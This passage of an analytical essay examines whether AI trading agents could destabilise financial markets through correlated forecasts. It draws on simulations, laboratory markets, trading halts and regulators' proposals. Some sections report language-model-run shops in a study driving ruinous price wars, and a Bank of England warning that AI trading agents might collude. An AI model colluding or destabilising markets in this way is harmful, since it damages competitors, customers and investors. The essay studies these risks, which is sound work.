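An algorithm counted in the first two rows may do no more than split a large order into small pieces, as the mutual fund company's program did in 2010. Anand and colleagues give a similar figure, 60 to 70 per cent of share trading in the United States and other major markets, but describe it as trading based on machine learning. The IMF applies its figure to algorithmic trading in general and says that other regions lag behind the United States. Neither figure measures how much trading depends on a language model.

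That share is much harder to count, because someone who asks a chatbot for advice and then places an order looks like any other customer. The available evidence suggests that it was small. The firms that IMF staff interviewed mostly used AI to produce a signal for an existing system or for a human trader. They expected people to stay involved in large decisions for another three to five years. These interviews are more than two years old, and language models have improved a great deal since. But in May 2026, the investor and researcher Paul Kedrosky told the Atlanta Fed panel that AI had a relatively small presence in trading.

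AI systems may destabilise a market even when they make up a small share of it. In Kedrosky's simulations, the market began to move in step, with repeated crises, once AI systems that could observe one another's effects made up about 6 per cent of it. That threshold depends on how strongly the agents respond to prices, which nobody has measured for the AI systems now in use.

The growth of ordinary algorithmic trading has not made individual shares more prone to sudden jumps. The IMF separated jumps in individual American shares from movements of the whole market and found that these jumps had become rarer, though they were more common when buyers and sellers were scarce. Other research that the IMF reviews similarly suggests that automation has made American government bonds easier to trade overall, though it may also have led to rare episodes in which trading becomes extremely difficult.

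### Funds and investors that rely on AI

Exchange-traded funds that use AI to choose and adjust their holdings come closest to a natural test. Together they held less than $1 billion when the IMF studied them. They replaced their holdings about once a month, while ordinary actively managed share funds took more than a year. Some traded even more during the market turmoil of March 2020, which the IMF sees as a possible sign of herd-like selling.

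That is weak evidence of herding. Turnover measures how much a fund trades, not whether it buys or sells, so two AI-driven funds could both have traded heavily while taking opposite sides. Almost every investor was also reacting to the same pandemic. A stronger test would compare the AI-driven funds' individual trades with each other's and with those of ordinary funds that had similar holdings beforehand. Even if that test showed herding, funds this small could hardly have moved the market on their own.

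Private investors might matter more, since many may consult the same few chatbots. Economists at the European Stability Mechanism, which lends to eurozone governments in difficulty, worry about "vibe trading", in which people ask a chatbot for a strategy and follow it without much thought. Paperjam's *How GenAI could trigger the next financial crisis* reports that they expect this to produce correlated strategies because the models learned from similar data, though this is a prediction rather than a measured effect.

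ChatGPT outages offer a way to test its effect on trading, because they cut off investors' access for reasons unrelated to the value of any share. Cheng, Lin and Zhao, in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that trading volume fell during outages, particularly in the shares of companies with recent news. Some investors therefore seem to rely on ChatGPT when they trade. The fall in volume doesn't show whether they trade alike, because it would occur whether ChatGPT's users normally bought from one another or all bought from other investors. To find out, researchers would have to see whether users' orders became less similar during an outage.

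Kedrosky's best example of automated herding comes from prediction markets where people bet on whether a politician will say a particular word at a press conference. Bettors tend to overestimate the chance of words they have heard of, so anyone who always bet "no" made money. Kedrosky says that about two hours after the *Wall Street Journal* reported this, many AI-written programs began betting "no" on everything, and the profit disappeared.

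Here similar programs made similar trades and moved prices, but they corrected an error instead of creating one. Their bets had no obvious effect on what the politician would say, so the price was tied to an event outside the market, and a program that bet "no" at too low a price would eventually lose money. A share's price is tied much less closely to anything outside the market. The programs' common source was a newspaper article, so programmers working with different models could have written the same rule.

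AI may also affect feedback indirectly, by changing how far ahead investors look. Foucault and two colleagues found that American stock analysts had become better at forecasting companies' earnings in the near future but worse at forecasting several years ahead. They link this to new kinds of data, which mostly help with near-term forecasts. In the laboratory market for chickens, feedback was stronger when people forecast only one period ahead. If investors come to rely on shorter forecasts, feedback could strengthen even if every investor used a different model. The evidence on analysts doesn't show that this has happened.

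### What the records leave out

No market movement so far can be attributed specifically to shared AI forecasts. Foucault told the Atlanta Fed panel that algorithms could cause herding by producing the market data that other algorithms learn from, but added that he had seen no research on this, at least in economics.

Better trading records would help only up to a point. Kirilenko and colleagues could see the account behind every trade, which is about as much detail as a market can provide, but they couldn't see what each trader's model predicted. Firms keep their models secret because their profits depend on them. If two funds sell the same share in the same second, a researcher therefore can't easily tell whether they used the same model, reacted to the same headline or hit the same loss limit.

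The lack of a proven case is also weak evidence of safety, because language models have only recently become good enough to manage money with little supervision. The danger Danielsson describes would also appear on perhaps one day in a thousand.

### Shared predictions on the road

Road traffic has a similar loop that is easier to see. A navigation app predicts how long each route will take, and drivers choose the fastest, which changes the travel times. The feedback is negative because a side road predicted to be quick attracts more drivers and becomes slower.

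Suppose the main road always takes 20 minutes, while a side road takes 10 minutes when empty and one minute longer for every 100 cars. If an app shows 1,500 drivers a time of 10 minutes for the side road and they all use it, the trip will take 25 minutes. If the app then shows 25 minutes, the next 1,500 will stay on the main road and the side road will be empty again, which is the same overshooting as in the farm market.

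In January 2018, Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 side streets to non-residents at rush hour because navigation apps were sending drivers through them. The closures are evidence that shared predictions can move a lot of traffic onto roads few outsiders would otherwise have found. They don't show how many of the drivers were following an app, or whether traffic swung back and forth as in the example.

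A single app guiding all 1,500 drivers can avoid the problem by allowing for its own influence. It could send 1,000 of them down the side road, and both routes would then take 20 minutes. With ten apps that each guide 150 drivers, the calculation is harder, because no app has data on how many drivers the other nine are about to send down the side road.

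## Design choices that could restore stability

A single navigation app can account for its own effect on traffic, but no trading firm controls enough of a stock market to do the same. Stabilizing the market therefore requires changing the feedback coefficient α, how quickly agents update, how correlated their errors are, or the rule they use to forecast.

### Weaker feedback

Central banking provides the clearest example. *Learning about monetary policy rules* (Bullard and Mitra, 2002) studies an economy in which people learn to forecast inflation and output while the central bank sets interest rates by a fixed rule. As in the earlier economy with a target range, higher expected inflation raises actual inflation if the bank does nothing.

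Suppose the bank raises its rate by φ points for each point of inflation and by ψ points for each point of output above normal. The equilibrium is E-stable if

κ(φ − 1) + (1 − β)ψ > 0

where κ is how much extra output raises inflation and β, which is just below 1, is the weight firms give to the future. Because 1 − β is tiny, nearly everything depends on whether φ is above 1, so that real borrowing costs rise with inflation.

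With one commonly used set of values for the rest of the economy, and no response to output, the largest eigenvalue is about 1.36 when φ is 0.5 and exactly 1 when φ is 1. Its real part falls to about 0.79 when φ is 1.5. The bank has changed how far people's forecasts move the economy without changing how they forecast.

The rule assumes that the bank can see current inflation. In Bullard and Mitra's model, a φ above 1 may not be enough for stability if the bank reacts to last quarter's figures or to forecasts and also reacts strongly to output.

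Share markets offer no such way to lower α. In the asset market, α equals 1/(1 + interest rate), so doubling the rate from 5 to 10 per cent would lower α only from 0.95 to 0.91 and would halve the asset's fundamental value. Longer forecasting horizons had a larger effect in the chicken market, cutting α to about 0.75, but only because the computer also traded on the longer forecasts.

### Trading halts

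A circuit breaker stops trading when prices have moved too far. American exchanges, for example, pause the whole share market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent. Forecasts can't move prices during the pause, but the feedback between forecasts and prices returns in full afterwards. Copies of a model given the same prices after the pause will probably make much the same forecast, so a halt helps only if something changes in the meantime, such as buyers arriving, someone correcting a false report, or an engineer switching off a faulty model.

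The record of market-wide trading halts is mixed. On four days in March 2020, US shares fell by 7 per cent, which triggered a halt each time. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended, and it found no sign that traders had rushed to sell as the market approached the limit.

China had a worse experience in January 2016. Its new rules paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On January 7 trading resumed after the pause, and prices reached the second limit within minutes. The regulator dropped the scheme after four trading days. Subrahmanyam had argued in 1994 that a trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it starts. China's two limits were also very close together, while the second American limit is at 13 per cent. Nobody knows what would have happened in either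 market without the halts.

Limits on price movements don't eliminate the swings caused by trend following either. In the earlier market of trend followers without anchors, the swings keep growing. If the exchange lets the price move by at most 2 a round, the swings stop growing but never die out, and the price keeps moving between about 17 above its fundamental value and 17 below.

A narrower measure would restrict only the AI agents. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI advisers that manage 5 per cent of a market of twenty American shares. These advisers follow programmed rules and aren't language models. Half of them reduce their holdings when volatility rises, and 30 per cent halve theirs after a loss of more than 15 per cent. Kohli measures how far the advisers' own trades push the market down in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods.

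Capping the agents' trades once their combined orders passed a threshold made those falls 27 to 59 per cent smaller. The tightest cap was in force on 54 per cent of days, so it was closer to a permanent limit on trading than an emergency measure.

Such a cap requires knowing the combined orders of all the agents, which no firm does. Kohli proposes that platforms pool encrypted totals, with random noise added to protect clients' privacy. The noise did no harm with 10 million clients, but with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, it triggered the cap on a further 23 per cent of days.

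### Slower or staggered updating

Slowing every agent down keeps overshooting from destabilizing the price under strongly negative feedback if it brings the gain below 2/(1 − α). A regulator could get a similar effect by letting only some agents update in each round, but the result depends on the schedule. The table shows how the price's distance from equilibrium changes when each updating agent adopts the last price as its forecast.

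| α | All update every round | A random half updates each round | Two fixed halves take turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | Grows 150% a round | Shrinks 25% | Grows 12% |
| −1.5 | Grows 50% | Shrinks 75% | Shrinks 13% |
| 0.95 | Shrinks 5% | Shrinks 2.5% | Shrinks 3.4% |
| 1.1 | Grows 10% | Grows 5% | Grows 7% |

The random schedule does better at −2.5 because it leaves some agents with quite old forecasts, which hold the average steady. When two halves of the agents take turns updating, every forecast in use is at most two rounds old. Neither schedule stabilizes the market at 1.1, and at 0.95 both make a shared mistake last longer.

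A voluntary scheme would probably break down. Suppose α is −1.5 and everyone has agreed to a gain of 0.05, so the price drifts back to equilibrium. A firm that breaks the agreement and predicts that the next price will equal the last one will make errors about a twelfth as large as everyone else's. Once enough firms do the same, the overshooting returns.

Exchanges can also slow trading with frequent batch auctions, which collect orders and match them all at one price. This removes the advantage of being a fraction of a second faster. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, identifies delayed price discovery as the drawback. Batching also makes everyone trade at the same moment, so it wouldn't spread trades out over time as staggered updates would.

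Kohli tested two ways of spreading out the agents' sales. Carrying out each trade over five days instead of one reduced the worst falls by 24 per cent, and carrying it out over ten days reduced them by 36 per cent. Giving agents different settings for their risk rules reduced the worst falls by 52 per cent, because the agents didn't all sell at the same level of volatility or loss.

Whether varied settings or slower trading worked better depended on the agents' selling rule. When every agent sold in response to volatility, varied settings cut the worst falls by 65 per cent and slower trading by only 19 per cent. The agents were mostly reacting to volatility that they all saw and hadn't caused, so selling more slowly didn't change the signal. When every agent sold after losses, slower trading cut the worst falls by 34 per cent, while varied settings had no clear effect. These sales were large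 and sudden, and spreading them out made one agent's sale less likely to trigger the next.

Kohli's market has no independent traders to buy the cheap shares or to sell ahead of a slow, predictable seller. Either could change the results considerably.

### Less correlated errors

Buying models from several vendors may do little to make forecasting errors less alike. Models from different companies share many errors, and agents that learn from the same prices can grow more alike as they trade. In Kohli's simulation, replacing one dominant provider with ten equal ones had no measurable effect on the worst falls.

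That last result may depend on the design of Kohli's market. Kohli's agents mostly use their opinions to choose between shares, so a shared opinion moves money from one share to another and seldom out of the market. Their risk rules cause the market-wide selling, and those rules don't depend on the vendor. In the one-asset laboratory markets, agents can't move money into another share, so variety among vendors could matter more.

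Spreading agents across several providers offers protection when one provider fails. When Kohli fed false bad news to a provider that served 80 per cent of the agents, the market fell by about 1.05 per cent, compared with 0.19 per cent when the affected provider served only 10 per cent. If the news reached every provider, the market fell by 1.2 to 1.3 per cent regardless of how many providers there were.

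Using different data might improve stability more than using different vendors, provided that firms didn't all buy the same data. Keeping signals private helped investors in the simulated fund, but it would conflict with disclosure rules, which exist to give every investor the same news at the same time.

Adding randomness to the agents' forecasts is the easiest option to implement and the most misleading. Suppose 100 agents each have a typical error of 10, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. If each agent adds independent noise with a typical size of 10, the correlation falls to 0.3. But the typical error of the average forecast rises from 7.77 to 7.84, because the shared error remains and the added noise doesn't fully average out. A regulator who monitored only the correlation would wrongly conclude that the market had become safer.

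Kohli's agents did even worse. When the noise was twice as large as the normal variation in their opinions, the worst falls grew by 12 per cent. The agents also traded about ten times as much, and their clients lost the equivalent of more than 2 percentage points of return a year.

### Agents with a different rule

A market of trend followers can become stable if enough agents (about 19 per cent in the earlier example) keep forecasting the fundamental value. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tried to create roughly this kind of agent for a market of shops, where the danger is a price war.

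Five firms, each run by a language model, sold the same product for 365 simulated days. Each unit cost them $1, and they paid $2 a day in overheads. Customers looked at a few firms and bought from the cheapest. A price cut by one firm pushed the others to cut their prices too. This feedback was positive, but it came from firms responding to rivals' prices rather than from forecasts of a market price.

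When customers compared three firms, 87 per cent of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67 per cent of those run by GPT 5.4 went bankrupt. The survivors then charged more than three times the unit cost. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt.

The researchers next told some firms to act as price anchors by never selling below cost and not matching competitors' price cuts. When customers saw only one firm each, three anchors out of five firms were enough to keep bankruptcies at 20 per cent or less. When customers compared three firms, more than 80 per cent of Gemini and GPT firms still went bankrupt with three anchors, and the Gemini market was rescued only when all five firms were anchors. When customers compared five firms, at least 65 per cent went bankrupt for every model, even with five anchors. Each figure comes from three runs, or 15 firms, so small differences mean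 little.

Training worked better than instructions. Karten and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, for keeping itself and the market healthy. They began with all five firms as anchors and reduced the number as the results improved. The share of firms that survived rose from 21 to 87 per cent. The survival rate of competitors running on the untrained model also rose, from zero to 68 per cent.

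The trained model scored 0.79 on the researchers' measure of economic alignment, against 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.38 for GPT 5.4. The comparison favors the trained model because the measure draws on the two kinds of market it was trained in, one of which tests whether buyers can detect fraud. It also faced frozen copies of the original model, and opponents that kept learning might find ways to exploit a firm that never matches their price cuts.

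This may be harder to apply to shares. The shops knew their costs exactly, so "don't sell below $1" was a sound anchor. Nobody can tell a trading agent a company's fundamental value with the same confidence.

### Who pays for the steadying

In the shop market, customers paid for the stability. Prices under the trained model settled near $2, while the simulation's figures suggest that five firms sharing about 30 sales a day could cover their costs, before a tax on cash, at roughly $1.30. The higher price may still be better than a price war that ends in a monopoly. But firms that all refuse to undercut one another look a lot like a cartel, whatever their intentions. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that AI trading agents might collude.

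The anchoring firms survived at least as often as their competitors. Karten and colleagues don't break profits down by type of firm, so the anchoring firms may still have earned less.

In a market for forecasts, the anchors would earn less than the trend followers. In the earlier example with 20 per cent anchors, the anchors missed by 7.6 and the trend followers by 2.4. Under the payment rule of the 2008 experiment, the trend followers would earn 88 per cent of the maximum and the anchors nothing. A fund that forecast like an anchor might be proved right when the bubble burst, but its investors could leave before then.

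A regulator could remove this penalty by requiring every agent to give fundamental value a 30 per cent weight in its forecast, because no agent would then fall behind a rival. This would fix the trend following, but the agents would probably take their estimate of fundamental value from the same source, so any error in it would be shared. If the estimate were 10 too high, the price would settle about 8.5 too high.

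Kohli's measures look cheaper. Slower trades, varied risk settings and a moderate cap together reduced the worst falls by 63 per cent, with no measurable cost to clients, partly because slower trades cost less to carry out. But all the agents adopted these measures at the same time. If one adviser sold slowly while the rest sold immediately, that adviser's clients would get the worst prices.

### What authorities have proposed

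Official warnings came before most of these experiments. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, named correlated trading and dependence on a few suppliers among the main risks in its 2024 report *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that AI-based strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and so amplify shocks.

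Progress on the supplier problem has been slow. British law lets the finance ministry bring critical suppliers under direct supervision. In April 2026, as Bruce reported for Reuters, a parliamentary committee complained that the ministry still wouldn't commit to doing this for major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year.

In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Bank deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) went further, asking whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims, though a firm has little reason to add an aim that lowers its profits. Reuters interpreted the speech as a possible move towards AI-specific rules, after years in which the Bank had called existing rules sufficient.

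Breeden presented these as questions for research. The Bank is studying them with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), launched that month, has language models manage portfolios in a simulated market and compares them with rule-based managers to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike. The work was still under way in late November, and no results had been published.

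*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), presented at the Jackson Hole conference in August, proposes segmented markets, which would keep part of the financial system in human hands as a fallback. The separation would have to be strict, because a firm that could trade in both parts would tend to carry price movements from one to the other. The human part could still be unstable, since human traders have also produced bubbles in laboratory markets.

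Warnings became more specific in November, when Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, spoke of traders relying on a small group of models with overlapping training data, and of agents that could speed up bank runs, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). The Bank of England still considered AI agents to be in limited use in critical financial functions. In its October survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, 46 per cent of responding firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

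The Financial Stability Board has drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, covering areas such as testing, management oversight and incident handling. They concern how each firm runs its own systems. But the Bank warned in its November assessment that AI agents could drain deposits or amplify market movements even when every agent works as intended, and a firm could not foresee that by testing only its own model.
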